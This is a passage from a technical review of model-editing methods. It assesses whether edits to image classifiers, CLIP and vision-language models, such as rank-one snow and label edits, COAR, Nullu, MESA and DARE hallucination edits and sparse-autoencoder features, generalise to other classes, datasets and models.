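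An edit that makes a model treat snow like road could reduce its accuracy on classes that depend on snow, such as "ski". Santurkar and colleagues checked the 246 ImageNet test images in which a segmentation model found snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. They report that the edit caused three errors, but if it also corrected any images, it must have caused more than three. Either way, the average loss is small. But 246 images spread over many classes are too few to rule out a larger loss in one or two of them, and Santurkar and colleagues advise against the edit where snow is essential for recognising a class.

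Their other practical case was CLIP, a model that matches images with text and so can classify a picture by comparing it with class names. Sticking a handwritten "iPod" label on a household object makes CLIP classify the object as an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six objects (a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle) with and without such a label, and edited the model to treat the written word as blank paper. They tried two versions of the edit, and both corrected every error. One used the labelled teapot. The other used an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word "iPod" typed onto it, so the edit had to carry over to different objects and from typed to handwritten text.

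Fine-tuning the later layers also corrected many of these errors, but the model then associated the word "iPod" with teapots and recognised real iPods less often. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the model to answer "teapot" when it sees a teapot labelled "iPod", and the model can do this by learning that the word means "teapot". The edit uses no class names and only requires the region with the writing to produce the same values as a blank region. The test covered only six objects and one word, so it does not show whether the edited model would ignore a label that says "taxi".

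### The larger test

Santurkar and colleagues generated images automatically so that they could test many more cases. They used a segmentation model to find a concept, such as wheels, in existing photographs, and a style-transfer model to repaint it, for example with a wooden texture. They edited VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. They made each edit using three or ten pairs of original and repainted pictures from one randomly chosen class, such as "car", and tested it on repainted pictures from that class and from others, such as "scooter".

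The score is the share of errors corrected:

$$\frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

Both counts cover only images that the model classified correctly before the repainting. If wooden wheels cause 100 errors and 75 remain after the edit, the score is 25%. If the edit causes more errors than it corrects, the score is negative.

Editing with three pairs from one class reduced errors in the other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points, equivalent to one error in five. The improvement extended to textures that the edit had not used. Santurkar and colleagues had three images of each style, so they built the edit with one wooden texture and tested it on the other two. Fine-tuning did well on the class that supplied the images, even with the held-out textures, but typically increased errors on other classes. Using more images, or tolerating a larger loss of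 overall accuracy, often increased the harm.

The rank-one restriction accounts for part of the difference. When Santurkar and colleagues kept the same objective but allowed any change to the layer's weights, the edit corrected far fewer errors, both in the class the pictures came from and in the others. They suggest that an unrestricted update overfits the few examples. They also departed from the original method by matching values across the whole picture instead of only where the concept appeared. This corrected more errors, probably because it also kept the values in the rest of the picture stable.

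### How general the result is

Santurkar and colleagues did not fully hold out the other classes. For each concept-style pair, they used 30% of the repainted test pool to choose the layer and the optimiser's settings, and that 30% included images from classes other than the one that supplied the edit. The reported improvements may therefore be somewhat higher than they would be for a class that played no part in those choices.

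The effect is probably modest because the search was small. For the VGG models, it covered only 20 options, from four layers and five combinations of learning rate and number of steps. The direction of the weight change still came from the one class. Fine-tuning had a similar search on the same validation images and still harmed the other classes, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the exact size of the improvement. The held-out textures also didn't influence the choice of settings, since the validation images used the same texture as the edit.

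The choice of concepts limits the result more. An automatic filter kept a concept only if at least three classes lost 15% or more of their accuracy when it was repainted, and if it appeared in at least a fifth of each class's test images. This selects concepts that several classes share, where an edit has the best chance of helping more than one class. Santurkar and colleagues also removed unsuitable pairs of concept and class by hand. For example, they dropped "dog" for individual breeds, because a model that treats every repainted dog as a terrier cannot be expected to recognise poodles.

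These exclusions are reasonable for the paper's question, but they leave mainly backgrounds and parts, such as roads, grass and wheels. They rule out cases like erasing "dog" from a model. So the experiments support the claim that an edit to a shared part or background carries over to other objects that appear with it. They don't show that a method tuned on dogs and chairs would also work on violins, which is the kind of transfer ProjectAway needs.

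The overall check for harm was also fairly loose. Santurkar and colleagues rejected settings that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by more than 0.25 percentage points. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, about 50 for each of its 1,000 classes, so an edit could pass with a net loss of 125 correct predictions, enough to misclassify every image in two classes. Nothing suggests that this happened.

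Style transfer may also have affected the results, because the same model repainted every image and may have left similar traces in all of them, which the edit may partly have corrected for. Testing on held-out textures does not rule this out, because they went through the same model. The tests on Flickr photographs of snow and on handwritten labels do, because the edit used an artificial picture and improved performance on real ones. Santurkar and colleagues took the settings for these tests from the synthetic experiments, which included snow as a style, but did not tune them on the real photographs. These tests, on about 130 photographs of snowy scenes and six household objects, provide good evidence that edits can carry over to other object categories, but weaker evidence about how large the effect usually is.

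### Editing newer classifiers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches that exchange information through attention. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for correcting such a model using a single misclassified image. A second network, trained on images with pieces of other images pasted onto them, selects a small set of parameters to change. Gradient descent then adjusts those parameters until the model labels the misclassified image correctly. The method fine-tunes a chosen part of the model without using a key for the concept or a value to replace it.

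Yang and colleagues mostly test each edit on the kind of mistake it was made to correct. They collected 2,354 natural photographs in 16 groups, each defined by a single confusion, such as volleyballs classified as basketballs or ambulances classified as minibuses. An edit made with one photograph counts as general if it corrects the others in its group, so success with volleyballs doesn't show whether the edit affects other objects. They also chose which layers to edit by experimenting on 100 volleyball images, so the volleyball group is not an entirely independent test.

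Two further groups mix classes: one has 860 generated oil paintings of 22 kinds of object, and the other has 1,092 generated images of 32 kinds of object under stage lighting. If the classes are about equal in size, roughly 95% of the comparisons in these groups test an edit on a different class from the one it was made with. These groups are the closest counterpart to the snow experiment, but their images share a style instead of a background. Yang and colleagues report that two earlier methods, KE and MEND, generalised poorly to the generated images. Their own method gave the best overall balance between correcting related errors and preserving other predictions, but that result is an average over 18 groups, and only two of them mix classes.

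The same comparison includes ROME, the rank-one method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and Yang and colleagues found that it showed little promise in vision transformers. This counts against rank-one updates as a general remedy, but the test differed from the 2021 one in more than architecture. Yang and colleagues obtained the target value by optimising towards a correct label for one image. Santurkar and colleagues took it from a matching picture without the snow, so their edit specified both the concept to change and its replacement.

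Yang and colleagues improved the test for side effects. They argue that most ordinary ImageNet images are too easy to reveal damage, because the model classifies them with a wide margin. They assembled 2,071 images close to the model's decision boundary, where a small disturbance can change the answer. The 2021 experiments used the easier kind of test for their 0.25-point limit.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) edit a model by switching parts of it off. Their method, COAR, divides a network into components, such as the 22,720 convolutional filters of a ResNet-50. It repeatedly disables random subsets of these components, records how the score for the correct class changes, and fits a linear regression to estimate how much each component contributes to each prediction. Shah and colleagues then set to zero the weights of components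 that matter much more for target images than for reference images.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues tried to make the classifier forget "chain-link fence" by disabling eight filters. Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. The same pattern held for new kinds of image, including sketches and another altered version of ImageNet. But the researchers had used images from other classes as references when choosing the filters, so the method had selected for leaving those classes alone. The classifier also still labelled one fence in five correctly, so the edit did not fully suppress even the label.

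A smaller edit shows how an effect can spread between categories. Shah and colleagues disabled three filters to correct a model that had misclassified an image of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Average performance did not change, but scores changed most, in both directions, on images that looked similar, including those of other pen-like objects. When they corrected each mistake in ImageNet's validation set separately, the median drop in accuracy was at most 0.2%. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the effect on objects similar to the edited one, which are the most likely to change.

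COAR also protected a CLIP model against written labels. Shah and colleagues used 15 pairs of images, with and without added text, to choose 300 components to disable. Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on held-out images with synthetic labels, and from 54% to 86% on photographs with real labels. The labels included "taxi", "twitter" and "EU", so this edit covered more than one word, unlike the "iPod" edit. But the test held out images, not objects or words, so the overall accuracy does not show how well the edit works on objects or words absent from the 15 pairs.

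The edits to models that rely on misleading cues targeted components selected using 20 training examples from every subpopulation. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background misleads the classifier about the kind of bird, the edit raised accuracy on the worst-performing subpopulation from 64% to 83%. Since every subpopulation contributed examples, this result measures generalisation to new images, not to unseen combinations of bird and background.

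### Edits meant to stay within one class

Two studies from 2025 treat effects on other classes as a fault to avoid. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats a misleading feature as an imaginary subclass and makes the model forget it by changing the one weight that contributes most to it. The paper claims that this does little or no harm to the remaining classes, but that does not show whether changing the same weight would also stop the model from using the misleading feature in another class.

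Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, start from a pretrained model and a version of it fine-tuned for some task. For each class *c* they average the last-layer representations of its images in both models and take the difference:

$$\kappa_c = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s;\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(s;\theta_{\text{pretrained}})\big]$$

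*f* is the model up to its last layer, *s* is an image of the class, and *θ* are the weights. Subtracting this class vector moves the class's representations back towards where they were before fine-tuning. An activation edit can subtract the vector only from representations close enough to the class average, or a short round of training can build the shift into the weights.

NegGrad, the comparison method, trains a model to get the chosen class wrong. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, and "others" means all the classes the edit was not meant to change.

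| Dataset | Erased class, before | Erased class, after | Others, before | Others, after | Others, after NegGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 43.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 11.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 15.6 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 99.3 | 28.2 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 2.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 73.5 | 13.5 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 13.6 |

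NegGrad erased the chosen class completely on all five datasets, but it severely reduced accuracy on the other classes. Class vectors preserved the other classes much better but erased the chosen class less reliably on two of the five datasets. On RESISC45, the erased class still had an average accuracy of 28.2% with class vectors. The standard deviation was 26 points, so the edit worked far better in some cases than in others.

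Kim and Do attribute the low interference to neural collapse, a tendency of trained classifiers to place their classes in evenly spaced, nearly perpendicular directions at the last layer. Moving one class then hardly affects the others. This explanation applies to the classes that a model has learned to tell apart, so snow has no direction of its own in that arrangement unless it is one of them. A vector for "police van" that left every other class alone would not change how the model classifies a fire engine on a snowy road.

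## Do hallucination edits hold on other datasets, objects and models?

ProjectAway erases one object at a time. Many later hallucination edits instead use a few directions that separate invented descriptions from accurate ones, whatever the object, and apply the same change to every caption. Such an edit needs no vector for "violin", so in principle it could stop a model from inventing violins even if its developers had only looked at invented benches and forks. But the directions come from a particular set of images, so developers can fit them to COCO much more closely than they could fit ProjectAway's four settings.

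The evidence that these edits transfer is mixed. Edits tuned on COCO also reduce hallucinations on a benchmark with many more kinds of object, but one edit has a much smaller effect on recent models than on older ones. None of the results below separates objects inside COCO's 80 categories from objects outside them.

### How the newer edits find a direction

Nullu, a weight edit from December 2024, is the simplest example. Its developers start with pairs of image descriptions, one accurate and one containing invented objects. They feed both to the model and record its representations at a given layer, a procedure called teacher forcing because the model processes a fixed text instead of writing its own. As Lee, Lee and Park set out in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026), the rest is linear algebra. If the rows of *X⁺* are the representations of the hallucinated descriptions and the rows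 of *X⁻* are those of the accurate ones, the difference is

$$E = X^+ - X^-$$

A singular value decomposition of *E* gives the few directions that account for most of the difference. With these directions as the columns of *V*, the edit replaces a weight matrix *W* with

$$W' = (I - VV^\top)\,W$$

The projection here removes the directions from the layer's output, for every image and every word. In the snow edit from the first section, the projection was on the other side of *W* and removed a direction from the layer's input.

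In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce MESA, an activation edit designed to fix a weakness they saw in earlier methods such as VTI. Those methods compare the model's representations of an image with its representations of a randomly masked or noisy copy, and treat the difference as the hallucination direction. But noise also changes the length and word choice of the model's responses, so the direction mixes hallucination with general writing style.

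MESA replaces the random noise with a learned disturbance:

1. The researchers run the model on an image and on several damaged versions of it (noisy, masked, blurred, or cut up and shuffled), and once with no image at all. Each time they save the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer.
2. They train a small network to add a limited disturbance to the image tokens, while the VLM itself stays frozen. One part of the training objective pulls the model's probabilities towards those for the damaged images. The other part holds them close to the original ones, except for the five or so most likely words, which may change freely.
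3. They subtract the disturbed representations from the original ones at each layer and take the main direction of the differences, *d*.
4. As the model writes, they replace each new word's representation *h* with *h* + *αd*, at every layer.

DARE, a weight edit by Lee and colleagues, extends Nullu's projection with directions from two more sources. The first is captions that the model generates itself. Lee and colleagues use CHAIR to find the first word that names an invented object, then record how the representation changes from one word to the next over the three steps leading up to it. The second is BEAF, a set of paired COCO photographs in which one of each pair has had an object removed. The researchers feed the model the same text with both pictures, so any difference in its representations comes from the image.

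DARE is therefore tied more closely to COCO's categories than ProjectAway was. The directions it takes from the model's own captions come only from hallucinations in the 80 categories that CHAIR recognises. Lee and colleagues also collect the steps before invented objects but not the matching steps before real ones, so some of these directions may reflect what happens whenever the model names any object, real or invented.

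### Where the edits were built and tested

| Edit | Source of the directions | Settings compared on | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectAway | The name of each object | COCO, with CHAIR | CHAIR on COCO; three captions from LLaVA-Bench |
| MESA | Images and learned disturbances of them | COCO, with CHAIR (strength *α*) | CHAIR on COCO; POPE on three image sources; AMBER; LLaVA-Bench |
| DARE | Paired descriptions; captions with hallucinations that CHAIR found; COCO photographs with an object removed | CHAIR (layers, number of directions, length of the window) | CHAIR and POPE on COCO; MME |

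Lee and colleagues use MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, to check that the edit has not damaged other abilities. The remaining tests differ in how far they go beyond COCO.

POPE has 27,000 yes/no questions, such as "Is there a bench in the image?", about images from COCO and two question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. The absent objects it includes are either random, common in the dataset, or "adversarial", meaning that they often appear alongside objects in the picture, as a fork might with a plate of broccoli. POPE changes the task, but it changes the photographs less than its three sources suggest, because A-OKVQA uses COCO images and GQA's come from Visual Genome, which overlaps heavily with COCO.

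AMBER has both captioning and yes/no questions, and covers attributes and relations as well as objects. Its labels include several hundred kinds of object, and some of its pictures come from outside COCO. Objects365 has its own photographs and 365 categories, which include most of COCO's. nocaps uses images from Open Images and has a separate group of pictures whose main objects are all outside COCO's categories, so it is the most direct of these tests for held-out objects. OpenCHAIR has no fixed list of objects. It uses generated images, and a language model judges whether the objects in a caption belong there.

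The main benchmarks for MESA and DARE do not include Objects365, nocaps or OpenCHAIR. Of the tests that Zhang et al. and Lee et al. report scores on, AMBER goes furthest beyond COCO's list of objects.

### Results on AMBER

Zhang and colleagues compared three edits to LLaVA 1.5 on COCO and AMBER. The hallucinated-object columns give the per-object CHAIR score in per cent, and the last two columns give recall, labelled "cover" in AMBER.

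| Edit | Hallucinated objects, COCO | Hallucinated objects, AMBER | Real objects mentioned, COCO | Real objects mentioned, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 10.6 | 77.7 | 50.9 |
| VTI | 12.0 | 6.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Nullu | 13.0 | 7.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 |
| MESA | 8.6 | 6.4 | 75.8 | 50.4 |

All three edits worked at least as well on AMBER as on COCO. MESA reduced the hallucination rate by 36% on COCO and 40% on AMBER, while Nullu reduced it by 3% on COCO and 30% on AMBER. If the edits had depended on details of COCO's images or labels, they should have worked less well on AMBER. This is the best evidence here that a hallucination direction can carry over to a new dataset.

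Zhang and colleagues chose *α* = 1.4 specifically for CHAIR, after finding that recall dropped sharply at 1.6, so they may have used a different strength on AMBER. If they retuned it, the AMBER result shows that the method transfers, but not necessarily that the finished edit does.

They also counted which hallucinated words became rarer. On both COCO and AMBER, MESA mostly removed common ones such as "chair", "car" and "person", and left rare words largely unaffected. They take this as a sign that the edit is selective. It is less reassuring about held-out objects such as violins, since the improvement on AMBER may come mainly from objects that COCO also covers. However, rare objects produce few hallucinations to begin with, so the counts alone cannot show that the edit fails on them. Separate AMBER scores for objects inside and outside COCO's 80 categories would help to settle whether the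 edit works on held-out objects.

### What the yes/no scores hide

POPE results usually appear as accuracy, which combines hallucinations (saying that an absent object is present) with misses (saying that a present object is absent). Zhang and colleagues also report precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"), from which we can work out how often each error occurred. The table shows this for the adversarial questions on GQA images, assuming 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. This split reproduces the reported accuracies.

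| Model | Edit | Accuracy (%) | Absent objects given a "yes" | Present objects given a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | None | 67.4 | 893 | 85 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | VTI | 78.3 | 432 | 218 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Nullu | 72.1 | 690 | 147 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | MESA | 79.6 | 447 | 165 |
| Qwen-VL | None | 73.5 | 49 | 745 |
| Qwen-VL | VTI | 80.5 | 152 | 434 |
| Qwen-VL | Nullu | 73.6 | 47 | 745 |
| Qwen-VL | MESA | 82.7 | 192 | 326 |

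The edits worked as intended in LLaVA. The unedited model answered "yes" for most of the absent objects. MESA halved the number of these errors, but the model missed 80 more objects that were present.

Qwen-VL had the opposite problem. It answered "no" for half of the objects that were in the picture and rarely answered "yes" for absent ones. MESA raised its accuracy by nine points by making it answer "yes" more often, but its hallucinations rose from about 49 to about 192. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a user, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would think hallucinations had fallen. Nullu had almost no effect on Qwen-VL, but there were few false "yes" answers to correct, so the result is weak evidence about whether Nullu transfers.

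The accuracy gains on POPE's COCO questions should also be read with care. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 85.5% to 90.3% for LLaVA on random questions, but the unedited model's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%, which would make the gain about two points. Lee and colleagues report a rise from 79.5% to 89.7% with DARE for LLaVA 1.5 on the same kind of question. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap between the two baselines, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

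### Newer models

Lee and colleagues tested DARE on three older VLMs and four recent ones, so their results show more directly than most how well it transfers between models. The scores are percentages of COCO captions with at least one hallucinated object.

| Model | Unedited | Nullu | DARE | Reduction with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 39% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 37% |
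| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 16.8 | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.2 | 37.8 | 36.8 | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.4 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.6 | 30.5 | 29.7 | 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.4 | 32.6 | 30.9 | 7% |

DARE lowers the score on all seven models, which supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that it does not depend on one model family or size. However, the relative reduction on the four recent models is only about a fifth of that on the older ones. The gap is smaller for the per-object score, which fell by 12 to 22% on the recent models and 28 to 40% on the older ones.

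The effect may be smaller because newer models write longer captions, which give errors more chances to survive the edit. Newer models may also represent hallucinations along more directions than DARE removes. Or the settings may suit LLaVA, on which Lee and colleagues did most of their analysis, better than they suit newer models. Layers 16 to 31 and two directions from the model's own captions worked best in their comparison, but there is no reason to expect the same values to be best in a network with a different number of layers. Retuning DARE for Qwen3-VL would be an easy way to test this last explanation.

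### Deciding what to erase

MESA and DARE alter every caption, but ProjectAway first has to detect which objects are hallucinated, so it can transfer only as well as its detector does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detectors, including ProjectAway's internal confidence, on six VLMs and 5,000 COCO images. They compared the detectors with a deliberately crude rule that uses only an object's position in the caption and treats later objects as more likely to be hallucinations.

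The scores below are AUROC, which is the AUC from the section on ProjectAway in per cent, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The position rule averaged 79.7 on COCO and internal confidence averaged 76.2. The best detector, which adds up the attention from a word to the image, reached only 81.3.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 images from Objects365:

| Model | Internal confidence, COCO | Position, COCO | Internal confidence, Objects365 | Position, Objects365 |
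|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.6 | 83.4 | 67.0 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.8 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 72.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.1 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 69.1 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 56.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.1 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69.8 | 72.2 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Average | 76.2 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 66.0 |

The average for internal confidence fell by about nine points. On Objects365 it put roughly one pair in three in the wrong order, so an edit that relied on it would target many real objects and miss many hallucinated ones. The other detectors also got worse, by between 6 and 13 points, even though Chen and colleagues chose any adjustable settings separately for each dataset. Labelling errors may explain some of the loss, because matching words to a longer list of categories creates more chances for error. As with AMBER, the scores combine new categories with those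 shared with COCO.

The position rule lost even more and, on average, fell slightly behind internal confidence. In Qwen3VL and InternVL2, hallucinations on Objects365 no longer reliably appeared late in the caption.

Some of the more accurate detectors were themselves measuring position. Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved it closer to the start of the text. In a second test, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which left the object's position about the same. Comparing the two tests, they estimated that position alone accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in score for the two attention-based detectors in LLaVA-1.5-13B. These two detectors also kept nearly all their accuracy when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. Their accuracy fell close to chance when a prompt asked the model to describe the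 smallest and least obvious things first.

Internal confidence passed these checks. It uses only the image tokens, so the preceding text cannot affect it, and its performance dropped to chance or below with a grey image, as it should for a detector that relies on the picture. It also added information when Chen and colleagues combined it with other detectors in the LLaVA models, but not much in newer models. So ProjectAway relies on a real visual signal, but the quality of that signal varies considerably between models and datasets.

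They also separated hallucinations that the model would still produce if given a grey image, which probably come from language habits, from those that depend on the picture. Detectors that use internal signals, including internal confidence, clearly beat simple measures of the model's uncertainty only on the first group. This is awkward for ProjectAway, because an edit to image tokens should affect hallucinations that come from language the least.

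### Shorter captions and changed wording

CHAIR favours shorter captions even more if hallucinations tend to come late. Zhang and colleagues found hallucinations in 48.8% of captions from the unedited LLaVA 1.5 with a limit of 512 tokens, while Lee and colleagues found them in 24.3% with a limit of 64. The two papers used different samples of images, but the shorter limit alone seems to halve the score, which is a larger reduction than any of the edits achieved on long captions.

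Zhang and colleagues show that this affects at least one published edit. VTI made LLaVA's captions 19% shorter and reduced the share with a hallucination by 17%. To find out why the captions were shorter, they fed the model fixed captions and measured, at each step, the gap in score between the best next word and the token that ends the text. VTI narrowed this gap throughout, so the model was closer to stopping. Shorter captions may not fully explain the drop in hallucinations. In Qwen-VL, VTI cut length by 15% but barely reduced recall, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. Cutting the unedited captions to the same length and scoring them again would show how much of that improvement remains when length is equal.

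Nullu hardly changed the length of the model's output, but it made common words less frequent and rare words more frequent. Zhang and colleagues worry that this makes the output less predictable. It could also make the CHAIR score misleadingly good, since CHAIR's word list may not include the rarer words. An open-vocabulary test such as OpenCHAIR or ALOHa could detect this.

Lee and colleagues found a different problem with Nullu-style edits. They looked at the points where LLaVA named an invented object and compared its score for that word with its score for a correct one. The correct word was often already among the model's top five candidates. The edit changed many probabilities, but the gap between the two words' scores mostly changed little, so under greedy decoding the model usually still chose the invented word. The edit also reduced the model's attention to image tokens in layers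 16 to 31 by 7.5%, which is undesirable in a method meant to keep captions faithful to the image.

Each paper proposes its own method as the remedy. The Qwen-VL results are fairly convincing evidence that MESA can reduce hallucinations without simply shortening the captions. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 38.7% to 29.0%, while recall stayed at 72.7% and the captions became slightly longer. In LLaVA, the share fell from 48.8% to 31.0%, but captions were 5% shorter and recall was about two points lower.

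It is less clear that MESA's direction is specific to hallucination. When Zhang and colleagues trained the disturbance only to imitate damaged images, the edited LLaVA hallucinated in 46.4% of captions. When they trained it only to preserve the original probabilities, with no hallucination signal, the figure was 41.6%. Training it to do both worked better than either alone, at 31.0%, but the part meant to protect ordinary writing reduced hallucination more on its own than the part meant to find hallucinations. Adding a random direction of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

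DARE reduces the loss of attention to 2.3%. Its main CHAIR test limits captions to 64 tokens, which leaves an edit less room to improve its score by shortening them, but also excludes the later part of long captions, where hallucinations are most common. Its main caption results report BLEU, a measure of overlap with human wording, instead of recall, so they do not show whether the edited model leaves out more real objects. In LLaVA, removing directions derived from the model's own captions lowered the score to 17.6%, compared with 20.5% for the Nullu-style directions, which supports the argument for studying the model while it writes. Adding the Nullu-style directions to an edit that already used those from the model's captions and the paired photographs made little difference (15.6% to 14.9%, with a spread of about 1.7 points).

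The runner-up words that Lee and colleagues describe also bear on whether these edits remove hallucinations or suppress them. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked word, whereas sampling sometimes picks a lower-ranked one. When Zhang and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to sampling from the 50 most likely words, the share of LLaVA captions with a hallucination rose from 48.8% to 52.8% without the edit and from 31.0% to 38.0% with MESA. The edited model still hallucinated much less often, but its rate rose by more, as we would expect if MESA had pushed some invented objects down the list of candidates without removing them.

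## Do edits to CLIP's features and attention heads carry to other datasets and tasks?

The edits in the previous section change the language model that writes a caption, but researchers can also edit the image encoder that supplies its visual information. LLaVA and many other VLMs take that encoder from CLIP, and some image generators use it too, so one edit to CLIP could in principle affect many systems. Evidence for this is limited, because researchers have mostly chosen an edit for one classification task and tested it on the same dataset. The main exception is an edit that counters misleading written labels, which also worked on three image collections that its developers had not used to build it.

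### How CLIP classifies an image

OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, a text encoder turns each text into a vector in the same space, and training moves matching pairs together and mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, a researcher encodes a sentence for every class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and chooses the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the picture:

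$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

The versions of CLIP discussed here use a vision transformer as the image encoder. It processes one token for each image patch, plus a class token that becomes the vector for the whole image. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head copies information from some of the patches into the class token. Every layer adds its output to the class token's current value, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from individual heads and other components.

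### Switching off attention heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to work out what individual heads do. They found that only the last four attention layers contribute much directly. Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so it can be compared with sentences. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 descriptions generated by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction explains the most variation in a head's output across images, removes that direction from the output, and repeats. The top descriptions for one head were all shapes, such as "An isosceles triangle", and for another they were places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". Many heads had no such clear role.

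The researchers then used these descriptions to edit CLIP for Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land, some of them misleading. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. A model that relied only on the background would get every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero even if such pictures were rare and its average accuracy was high.

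Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand and replaced each location head's contribution with its average over many images, so it no longer varied from image to image. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result. The scores are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| CLIP model | Location heads off | Random heads off, best of five | Unedited |
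|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.9 | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 37.2 |

The edit helped all three models, but by very different amounts. In ViT-L/14 it gained 25 points, but a lucky choice of random heads gained 10, so the descriptions account for perhaps 15. In the other two models, the edit beat random heads by five or six points.

The researchers found the location heads without Waterbirds labels, which leaves less room for overfitting than choosing heads by their effect on the score. But they knew the background was the problem, and they decided by hand which heads counted as location heads. Switching off the same heads on a second dataset with misleading backgrounds would test whether the edit transfers.

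The edit also changes only what each head adds directly to the final vector. Later layers still receive the head's original output and can pass on information about the background.

### Suppressing features of a sparse autoencoder

A head often handles many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives finer control by rewriting a representation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, or dictionary:

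$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j$$

The first equation encodes *x* as feature strengths, where *f<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of feature *j*. The function *σ* sets most strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the largest ones. The second equation decodes the strengths into a reconstruction *x̂*, using a direction *n<sub>j</sub>* for each feature and a learned offset *b*. Training minimises the difference between *x* and *x̂* while keeping few features active. Training doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

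Setting feature *j* to zero removes its term from the sum:

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\,n_j$$

Suppose a representation has two numbers, in which "bird" has the direction (1, 0) and "water background" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the offset is zero, "bird" has strength 2 and "water background" has strength 5, the representation is (5, 4). Setting the water feature to zero leaves (2, 0), which still has a component of 1.2 along the water direction because the two directions overlap. The projection used in earlier sections would remove that component, but it would also remove part of "bird". So an SAE edit can switch a feature off and still leave information that a linear probe could detect.

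The formula starts from *x*, so it keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. An edit that starts from the SAE's reconstruction, *x̂*, loses that part, and the loss can do more damage than changing the features. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's last-layer class token with its reconstruction without changing any features. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 56.6% to 36.3%.

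### How many features can steer CLIP

In April 2025, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many SAE features can control CLIP's output. They trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features for a representation of 768 numbers. They then forced one feature at a time to a high value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. If *P<sub>i</sub>* and *P̃<sub>i</sub>* are the probabilities for image *i* before and after, the steerability of a feature is in effect

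$$S_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \tilde{P}_i - P_i \rVert^2$$

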